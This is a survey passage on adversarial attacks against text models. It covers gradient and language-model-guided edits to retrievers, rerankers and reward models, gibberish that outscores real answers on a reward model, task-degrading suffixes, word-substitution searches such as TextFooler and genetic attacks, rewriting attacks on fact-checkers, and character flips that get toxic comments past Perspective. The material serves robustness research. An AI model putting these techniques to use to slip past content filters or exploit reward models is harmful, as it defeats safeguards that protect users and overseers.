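Gradient-guided search is also common against models that output a score instead of text. A retriever scores how well documents match a search query, a reranker reorders the best results, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue that failures are easier to define for these models than for models that generate free text. An irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one, regardless of topic.

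The attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. A beam search keeps 16 versions and tests 256 candidates per step, for up to 512 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps, counting each failure as 512 steps.

| Source of the edits | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
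| HotFlip's gradient estimate | 100% (16) | 98% (62) | 95% (94) |
| Suggestions from a language model | 100% (34) | 94% (88) | 99% (49) |
| Simple character and word changes | 99.7% (63) | 94% (122) | 93% (98) |

Using the gradient saved many steps on the retriever and some on the reranker. On the reward model, a language model's suggestions worked faster, and they require only the attacked model's scores, not its parameters or gradients. Tamber and colleagues conclude that researchers have focused too much on HotFlip and GCG. Adversarial training with several kinds of attack reduced HotFlip's success on the reward model to 65%, but the language model's suggestions still succeeded 97% of the time.

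The near-perfect success rates partly reflect the large budget and the attacker's knowledge of the query. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. They used HotFlip to write documents that match a set of training queries, added 50 of them to the collection, and counted how often at least one appeared in the top 20 results for new queries. The documents therefore had to work like universal triggers. The table shows the success rates on three collections of search queries and questions.

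| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are of the older BERT type, while the other six build on large language models. Contriever's result is explained by how it scores matches. It represents queries and documents as vectors, multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results, so a document can score highly just by having a long vector. For the query (1, 0), a relevant document at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9, but an unrelated one at (3, 6) scores 3. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length and would give 0.99 and 0.45.

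Nobody knows why GTE resisted every attack, because its developers have not published how they trained it. Li and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 retriever one of GTE's design features, attention in both directions, but this did not consistently make it more robust. A score of zero shows only that this search failed, and a different one might succeed. Documents made for one retriever succeeded less than 1% of the time against any other, even Contriever.

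Reward models can fail on nonsense text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. They had the language model Qwen3-8B write answers, then decoded its token numbers with the reward model's different vocabulary, which turned the answers into a jumble of fragments from several languages. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to raise the reward model's score for the jumble, without using the reward model's gradients.

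After training, the gibberish scored 33.6 on average, while GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts averaged 17.5. In a second version, which shuffled the vocabulary at random, the average was 43.8, and all 800 outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answer. The reward model therefore gives high scores only to particular kinds of nonsense, which the search had to find.

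### Making a model less useful without task labels

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for triggers that make a chat model worse at ordinary tasks, using a search that had no access to the tasks or the right answers. In place of a label, they used the first token the model would have generated.

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.8 of starting its answer to an instruction with "The". If adding a phrase reduces this to 0.05, the loss for "The" rises from 0.22 to 3.00, and the phrase scores the difference, 2.77. A small language model proposes phrases of up to 32 tokens, and reinforcement learning trains it to propose high-scoring ones. The program does this for 14,824 instructions without answers and keeps the highest-scoring phrase.

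Wu and colleagues made one such suffix for each of four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and added it unchanged to the questions of nine benchmarks. Scores fell by 40 percentage points on average, and they fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A suffix from GCG lowered scores by 24 points, and a trigger in the style of Wallace and colleagues had no effect on average. Each method kept its original objective, and the trigger went before the question instead of after it, so these results are not directly comparable.

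The score concerns only the first token, but the models tended to fail differently. Wu and colleagues had three people classify 250 failures per model. For Qwen2.5 7B, 88% were answers that broke off almost immediately, while for Mistral 7B, 97% were long, off-topic texts. Most of the Llama model's failures were well-formed but wrong answers.

### Valid test cases without an original label

In classification, an adversarial example is valid if the original label is still correct. Free text has no original label, so researchers need some other reason to call the output a failure.

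GPT-2's output in this experiment counts as a failure because the text is unacceptable in almost any setting. Readers have to judge this case by case, and the result depends on where they draw the line, as the difference between 98% and 63% shows. Whether the model made a mistake is also debatable. GPT-2 learned to continue text as it appears online, where nonsense followed by the name of a racial group may well precede abuse. The output is harmful either way, but it is not wrong in the sense that a misclassified film review is. The last word alone gave 2%, which rules out the possibility that any mention of the group would have had the same effect. Comparing the same user texts with and without the trigger would be a stricter test.

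Evaluating suffixes on a benchmark, as Wu and colleagues do, reintroduces labels, but those labels are correct only if the suffix leaves the task unchanged. If a suffix contained an instruction to reply with a single word, a very short reply would follow that instruction, and the lower score would be little evidence of a weakness. Wu and colleagues plan to share the suffixes only with vetted researchers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they change the task. The same doubt applies to Akar's readable suffixes, since a sentence that reliably makes several models answer in German may simply be an instruction to do so.

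When a model gives scores, an attack can be judged by comparing two texts, without knowing the ideal score for either. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, for example, is plainly worse than a real answer. The comparison is less clear when Tamber and colleagues edit a rejected answer. If the answer was rejected for a wrong date, a single swap could correct the date and the higher score would be deserved, but their criterion would still count the edit as a successful attack. Another of their tests avoids this problem by inserting a random, unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred answer. This should never raise the score, but it did in 31% of cases for the retriever, 21% for the reranker and 2% for the reward model.

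When the target is a neuron or feature, a prompt is useful if it shows what the target normally responds to, even if the model makes no mistake. Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts with the highest activation can be misleading about this. Cardoso and colleagues checked by having three people, one of them an author, rate how clearly prompts showed the known patterns of 60 features. GCG does nothing to make its prompts readable, but their ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.65), and nearly all of those that activated a feature more than the strongest example from existing text were interpretable.

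## Searching for word substitutions without gradients

HotFlip, the trigger search and GCG all rely on gradients. A black-box attacker has to search with the model's outputs alone, and most such attacks replace words with near-synonyms. The search is hard because there are so many combinations. If each word in a 20-word text has five possible replacements, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions of the text.

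### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. Like the search that changed "superb" to "splendid" in the earlier review, it ranks words by deleting them and then works down the list. In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "The story is dull and the jokes feel stale" negative with a probability of 0.94.

1. Deleting "dull" lowers the probability to 0.71, "stale" to 0.78 and "jokes" to 0.90, and the other six words hardly matter. If a deletion flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It then drops function words such as "the" from the ranking.
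2. For the top word, "dull", it lists up to 50 words with the most similar embeddings. These embeddings come from earlier work that moved synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, so "dull" should not bring up "exciting". Suppose the list is "boring", "drab", "muted", "blunt" and "bore".
3. It removes "bore", which is a different part of speech. It also removes "blunt", because a separate network that compares whole sentences finds the new sentence too different from the old one.
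4. It runs the classifier with each remaining word. "Boring" gives 0.96, "drab" 0.86 and "muted" 0.62. None of them flips the label, so the program keeps "muted", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "stale".
5. Here "outdated" gives 0.57, "old" 0.44 and "antiquated" 0.38. Two of these flip the label. The program now chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, say "old", even though "antiquated" lowers the probability further.

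The result is "The story is muted and the jokes feel old". The search took 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates. If the program reaches the end of the ranking without flipping the prediction, the attack fails.

TextFooler saves queries by ranking the words only once, on the original text, and deciding on each word in turn without revisiting it. Replacing "dull" might make "jokes" more important than "stale", but TextFooler would still try "stale" first.

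### Results on BERT

In 2019, BERT was among the strongest text classifiers. Jin and colleagues attacked versions of it trained for several tasks, testing the attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
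| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The attack needed between five and eight queries per word of text. Older networks did even worse than BERT, and a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB fell to 0.3%. The fake-news classifier resisted the attack best because the attack could easily make real news look fake but had trouble making fake news look real.

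The ranking step contributes a great deal to the attack's success. When Jin and colleagues instead picked words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI.

The adversarial examples transferred only moderately to other models. When examples that fooled one IMDB classifier were given to two others, those classifiers still labeled 75% to 90% of them correctly. On SNLI, the range was 49% to 68%. An attacker who cannot query the target and attacks a substitute model instead therefore loses much of the effect.

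### Breeding combinations of swaps

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions of a text at once and recombines them. The attack tries to make the model predict a chosen label, and a version's fitness is the probability the model gives to that label.

To mutate a text, the program picks one word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the same kind of synonym embeddings. It takes up to eight of those neighbours, keeps the four with the highest language-model probability in that context, and replaces the word with the one that gives the highest fitness. Sixty mutations of the original text make up the first generation.

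If the fittest version gets the target label, the search ends. Otherwise, that version passes unchanged into the next generation, and the program fills the other 59 places with children. For each child, it draws two parents with probability proportional to fitness, takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and then mutates the child. The search stops after 20 generations even if it has not succeeded.

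In the review about the dull story, suppose a tiny population of three has these members:

| Changed word | Fitness (probability of "positive") | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|
| dull → muted | 0.38 | 47.5% |
| stale → antiquated | 0.36 | 45% |
| story → tale | 0.06 | 7.5% |

A child of the first two has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both "muted" and "antiquated". With both, the probability of "positive" is 0.62, so the label flips. Crossover can combine swaps that the program found separately, and a poor early choice need not ruin the search, as it can in a greedy search.

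Alzantot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network trained on IMDB reviews, which were cut to 100 words, and allowed changes to at most 20% of the words. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search that applied the same mutation to a single version of each review succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. On SNLI, where hypotheses average nine words and the limit was 25%, the genetic search succeeded 70% of the time and the greedy search never succeeded. One successful attack made the network classify a negative review as positive, mainly by replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", and "kids" with "youngsters".

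### Swarms and masked language models

Particle swarm search also keeps many versions of the text, but it moves them towards good solutions instead of breeding them. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) adapted it to word substitution in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*. Their program records the best form each version has had and the best form found by any version. In each round, a version may copy some words from its own best form and some from the overall best. Early rounds favour the version's own best, so that the swarm explores, and later rounds favour the overall best. Each version may also receive a random new substitution, which becomes less likely as more words change and stops once half of them differ from the original.

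Zang and colleagues also took replacements from a different source, HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same units as a sense of the other. This gives more options than a thesaurus, which has no synonyms for many words, such as proper nouns. The attack made a recurrent network misclassify every IMDB review they tried.

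Other attacks get their replacements from a masked language model, a network such as BERT that is trained to fill gaps in text. The program hides a word and takes the model's most likely suggestions for the gap. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, list three well-known examples: BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE. The suggestions fit the sentence better than dictionary synonyms, which may belong to another sense of the word. But, as with words chosen for their similar embeddings, a suggestion may mean the opposite of the word it replaces, so these attacks depend heavily on the filters that follow.

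### When greedy search has a guarantee

Finding the best set of word swaps is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every classifier. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, and also show when a greedy search will still do reasonably well.

Let *f*(*S*) be the highest score for the target label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set *S*. The function *f* is submodular if changes have diminishing returns:

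*f*(*X* ∪ {*w*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*w*}) − *f*(*Y*) whenever *Y* contains all of *X* but not *w*

In the invented review, changing "stale" alone raises the probability of "positive" from 0.06 to 0.36, a gain of 0.30. After "dull" has been changed to "muted", the same change raises it from 0.38 to 0.62. This gain of 0.24 is smaller than the first, which fits the definition.

If *f* is submodular, a greedy search that makes the most useful change at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain for that number of changes. This does not guarantee that the label will flip. If the best pair of swaps raises the score from 0.06 to 0.62, the greedy search is only guaranteed to reach about 0.41.

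Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of network, under strong assumptions:

- The first is a convolutional network, which slides filters over the text. It must have no dropout or softmax layer, its windows must not overlap, and its final weights must not be negative. The attacker may only use replacements that do not lower any filter's response.
- The second is a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number. Its weights on that state and on the output must be positive, and its activation function must never fall and must flatten out as its input grows.

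BERT meets neither set of conditions. TextFooler also differs slightly from the greedy algorithm in the theorem, because it ranks the words once instead of comparing all possible changes at every step.

The assumption of diminishing returns can easily fail. For example, a classifier might call a review negative if it contains any strongly negative word. If the only such words are "dull" and "stale", replacing either one would have almost no effect, but then replacing the other would flip the label.

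Changing several words together can help in practice. Lei and colleagues used gradients to pick five words at a time, then tried combinations of replacements. This fooled a convolutional fake-news classifier on 45% of texts, compared with 28% for changing one word at a time, and took about a fifth as long. They attribute part of the advantage to random noise in this classifier, which can hide the effect of changing a single word.

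### Comparing the searches under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had published for the genetic attack, with 99.7% against 97% on IMDB and 95.8% against 70% on SNLI. These results are not directly comparable, because the two attacks used different filters as well as different search methods, and the SNLI figures came from different networks.

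In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues separated the two effects by running both searches under the same constraints, once with TextFooler's and once with much stricter ones. They attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 film-review sentences from MR.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
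| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser filters. Under the strict constraints, the genetic search's advantage was only about a dozen texts, and it used over 160 times as many queries. Under the looser ones, it used 42 times as many. The choice of search changed the success rate by at most four percentage points, compared with about 80 for the choice of constraints.

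Published results also conflict on whether training on these examples makes a model more robust. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of them to the training data and saw no benefit on new texts, although the retrained network classified nearly all of the added examples correctly. Jin and colleagues modestly improved BERT's accuracy under attack on MR, from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on MR with five random seeds and found no significant change.

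### Teaching a network to imitate HotFlip

An attacker can also compute gradients on their own model and apply what they learn to the target model. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate HotFlip's choices. They called it DistFlip, after distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

They first trained their own classifier to detect toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions, then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each a toxicity probability below 0.15. Each flip became a training example, consisting of the text before the flip, the position HotFlip chose and the new character. DistFlip learned from tens of thousands of these examples to predict the position and the character from the text alone. It needs no gradient and takes 12 milliseconds per flip, no matter how long the search that produced its training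 data took.

| Method | Flips needed to change the label | Time per attack, relative to DistFlip |
|---|---|---|
| DistFlip | 5.1 | 1 |
| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 19 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 39 |
| HotFlip with extra checks on the real model | 3.2 | 108 |
| Random flips | 56 | – |

DistFlip is nearly as good as the ordinary HotFlip it imitates, so much of what the gradient search finds must follow regular patterns, such as which letters of an insult to change. The best version of DistFlip learned from the slowest search in the table but did not match it.

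Gil and colleagues then attacked Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labelled them toxic, then submitted the results to Perspective, which they had not used in the search. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after five flips per comment. Perspective changed its label for 42% of the comments from toxic to "uncertain" or non-toxic. Turning "die" into "dke" in one comment lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.32. People still saw the altered comments as toxic almost as often as the originals.

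### When the model returns only a label

TextFooler and the genetic search compare probabilities, but many language-model services return only text. An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot tell whether a swap that leaves it unchanged has helped.

An attack can start from a text that already fools the model and work backwards. The method in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) replaces words at up to 30% of the positions with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words one by one for as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic search improves the remaining substitutions. Such attacks can require many queries because each restoration needs another one.

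*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) instead prompts the model to state its confidence. One prompt requests up to 20 guesses at the label, and a second requests a confidence level for each guess, from "Lowest" to "Highest". The program combines the answers into an estimated probability for each label. It then tries synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps a swap if it lowers the estimate for the current label. The table compares this attack with SSPAttack on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. SSPAttack is an earlier attack that starts from a heavily altered text and works back towards the original.

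| Task | Success, stated confidence | Success, SSPAttack | Queries per success, stated confidence | Queries per success, SSPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19.7% | 9.7% | 26 | 83 |
| AG News | 30.7% | 26.7% | 42 | 153 |
| StrategyQA | 45.7% | 29.7% | 11 | 20 |

The query counts cover successful attacks only. Averaged over all attempts on SST, SSPAttack used fewer queries, 11 compared with 22.

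The stated confidence was a good guide to whether the model was right on SST but a poor one on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The attack still did best on StrategyQA, probably because Llama answered only 60% of these questions correctly before the attack, little better than guessing, so many of its answers were easy to change. In one SST example, the program flipped the label by changing a "refreshingly serious look" to a "blithely serious heed", which is barely English.

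### Learning which replacements work

TextFooler and the genetic attack start their searches from scratch on every text. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an attacker on one particular target. The attacker is a masked language model that suggests replacements, and reinforcement learning rewards it for lowering the probability the target assigns to the correct label. To attack a new text, RL-ATTACK ranks tokens by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 suggestions for each of the top three.

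The attacks targeted BERT classifiers for SNLI and MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied texts. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy after each attack and the average number of queries. The last row covers four attacks that use only the predicted label.

| Attack | SNLI accuracy | Queries | MultiNLI accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 0.9% | 15 |
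| The same without training | 5.7% | 18 | 3.0% | 14 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.7% | 16 | 7.9% | 19 |
| TextFooler | 4.0% | 60 | 9.6% | 78 |
| Label-only attacks | 1.3% | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1,000 |

The untrained version did nearly as well as the trained one, so learning explains only a small part of the result. The query counts leave out the many queries made to the target during training. The attack may also succeed because Chen and colleagues do not require synonyms or correct grammar, and the final setting does not reward preserving the meaning. In one published example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g". Comparing its success with TextFooler's has the same problem that Morris and colleagues found, because the two attacks differ in their constraints as well as their search.

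### Rewriting whole sentences

Language models can also rewrite the entire text. Bethany and colleagues attacked four fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a claim and return only "true" or "false". One agent, running on GPT-4o, rewrites the claim without changing its meaning. If the rewrite fails, a second agent uses the earlier attempts to revise the first agent's instructions. Automatic checks reject rewrites that change the meaning or read badly, and each claim gets at most ten tries.

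For comparison, Bethany and colleagues ran TextFooler, CLARE and two attacks that misspell words. These attacks need a model's output probabilities, so the researchers ran them on a substitute model and then tested the resulting texts on the real systems. The table gives the success rates on 500 political claims.

| System | Best word or character attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
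|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

ClaimBuster is an older system that matches keywords, and its "not enough information" replies counted as errors in the test. The other three use language models and web searches, and Verifact and ICL ran on models from 2024.

Bethany and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from rewriting sentences instead of swapping words, because even the version with fixed instructions did far better than the older attacks. But that version also tested its rewrites on the real system, so the comparison does not separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of testing. The older attacks were also limited to ten queries, which would be too few for TextFooler to delete each word once in a typical claim of about 100 characters. A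 fairer test would give both kinds of attack the same feedback and enough queries to use it.

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read, and they often added hedges such as "reportedly". Simplifying the text before fact-checking lowered the attack's success to 10% on Perplexity, 11% on ICL and 21% on Verifact.

### A search that found almost nothing

Greedy word swaps can also fail almost completely. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tried them on a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written text. BERT proposed the replacements, and at each step the program was meant to keep the one that lowered the detector's score most. On 49 of 50 texts, it found no substitution that lowered the score enough to be worthwhile.

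Creanga and Dinu infer that the detector relies on a signal spread across the whole text, since the search should have found any small set of giveaway words. This is plausible, but a greedy search would also stall if the score moved only after several words had changed. The detector's scores for machine-written text averaged above 0.99, where even a useful swap may hardly change the probability. A genetic search, or one that changes several words at once, would better test whether a combination of swaps could work.

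The detector was not robust in general. Without any search, replacing a fifth of the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets got 41% of machine-written texts past it. The detector also labelled 76% of a set of formal texts written by humans as machine-written.

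## Automatic filters for meaning and grammar

A search may try hundreds of candidates per text, far too many for people to check, so attacks use automatic constraints to filter out candidates that change the meaning or don't read acceptably. Morris and colleagues found that these constraints mattered far more than the search method.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds. For each kind, they show an edit that violates it, always altering the same line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

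- **Semantics:** the text must keep its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this rule.
- **Grammaticality:** the edit must not add errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- **Overlap:** the new text must share most of its characters with the old one. "5umm3r's" is a step in the wrong direction, and several such edits together break the rule.
- **Non-suspicion:** readers must not suspect an alteration. "Am I gonna compare thee" is a giveaway because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

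The constraints that matter depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. A pirated document only has to be understandable, because the people who download it know that somebody has altered it and don't mind.

Non-suspicion is the same as naturalness, but none of the four is the same as validity. Semantics comes closest, although a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. For example, a negative review that calls a film "boring" is still negative if the word is changed to "baffling".

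### What each filter lets through

The most common filter compares the embeddings of the old and new words and rejects pairs with a low cosine similarity. The synonym embeddings in TextFooler and the genetic attack keep dictionary opposites apart, but they don't prevent other changes of meaning. In one of TextFooler's examples, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

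Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the lists from which attacks choose replacement words in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, generated 30 candidates for each in three ways, and classified the candidates using the dictionary database WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind per list.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
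|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

This count is harsh because WordNet leaves out many usable replacements, which then fall under "anything else". But even a dictionary is a poor source if the program ignores word senses. The PWWS attack takes its candidates from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee found that 75% of its 26,600 replacements matched the wrong sense of the original word. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it" is an error of this kind. The 75% is approximate because a program had to guess the sense of each original word.

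A part-of-speech filter would not have stopped "motorbike", which is a noun like "ride". The filter also depends on a program that labels the words and sometimes gets them wrong. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "is biking" to "is motorcycle" in a sentence about a man.

Sentence encoders are meant to catch changes in meaning that word filters miss. An encoder turns a whole text into one vector, and the filter compares the vectors of the original and edited texts. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which was trained partly to predict text from its surroundings. As a result, like ordinary word embeddings, it can give opposites similar vectors. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, measured a USE similarity of 0.90 between "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad", which is above TextFooler's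 acceptance threshold of 0.878.

Raising the threshold does not necessarily solve the problem. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had online workers rate individual word replacements from four attacks, shown in context. BAE had the strictest sentence filter, requiring a similarity of 0.936, but no word filter. Its replacements got the lowest ratings, averaging 1.85 on a seven-point scale of agreement that the meaning was preserved. BAE takes its candidates from BERT, which picks words that fit the sentence whether or not they preserve the original meaning.

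The sentence filter removes some absurd candidates. In a remark about animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't. However, removing the filter only lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences (MR) from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the filter had stopped few attacks.

One reason may be that TextFooler's published pseudocode compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so a text can drift a little at every step. The finished examples against BERT had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.65 on MR and 0.45 on SNLI.

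Grammar checkers work with rules. LanguageTool, which Morris and colleagues used, has thousands of rules for English, but Chiang and Lee found that it misses most wrong verb forms. Edit limits are easier to enforce, since a program only has to count changed words or characters, but an edit within the limit can still change the meaning. TextFooler changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" by replacing one word in eight.

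### How the question affects the ratings

Jin and colleagues had human readers check TextFooler's output on 100 examples from MR, made against a recurrent network, and 100 from SNLI, made against BERT. Two native English speakers rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar ratings were about 0.2 points lower than for the originals on a five-point scale.

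Morris and colleagues asked a different question and got much worse results. They showed ten online workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. On a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("Agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

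They attribute the difference to the wording. Two texts that share most of their words look similar even if the few changed words reverse the meaning. TextFooler changed three of the 13 words in the sentence about the "riveting" ride. A reader could reasonably call the two versions similar, but hardly anyone would agree that the changes preserve the meaning. Hauser and colleagues add that workers who have to compare two long documents may not bother to look for the changes.

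On MR alone, TextFooler's rating was 3.37, which would be 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported. The difference between the questions may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different readers and attacked different models. Neither study published ratings for both questions on the same examples.

Jin and colleagues also asked readers to label the texts, which tests validity more directly. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. This agreement is compatible with the low ratings for meaning, because a film review can change a good deal without changing sentiment. In inference tasks, replacing a single word can change the label. A premise that mentions a kid who is running entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

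The altered texts often failed the other constraints too. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". In 3,115 examples, the number of plural-type words after "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294. Readers distinguished original MR sentences from TextFooler's versions with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

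### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. To set the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, they asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of each pair. They chose 0.9, whereas TextFooler's implementation uses 0.5. With the word threshold fixed, they generated examples at five thresholds for sentence similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, had people rate 100 examples from each, and chose 0.98. They also replaced USE with a version of BERT trained to measure similarity, and added LanguageTool to check grammar.

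The average rating for meaning rose to 4.18 on MR, 4.06 on full film reviews (IMDB) and 3.94 on Yelp. Readers' accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 59%. The share of examples with new grammatical errors fell to zero, but only because the checker used to measure the errors had already filtered out those examples.

The attack's success rate on BERT fell sharply. The table shows success rates with TextFooler's filters, with the adjusted filters, and with one of the three adjusted filters removed.

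| Filters | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Adjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold matters most. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDB slightly more often than TextFooler, even with a sentence threshold of 0.98. The grammar check made almost no difference, which fits the finding that it misses many errors. The other two filters may also have removed most ungrammatical candidates first.

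These figures show how many attacks each filter stops. They don't show how many of those attacks would have produced valid examples.

### Training on the filtered examples

If TextFooler's examples are often invalid, training a classifier on them with their original labels might teach it mistakes, and better examples might be more useful. Morris and colleagues tested this on MR. They generated examples from 9,595 training sentences, 7,382 with TextFooler and only 825 with the adjusted attack, then added each set to the original data and retrained BERT.

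TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the adjusted ones slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. The results varied so much between random seeds that Morris and colleagues suspect the improvement reported by Jin and colleagues was luck, if it came from a single training run. The test also can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number, because one set was nine times as large as the other.

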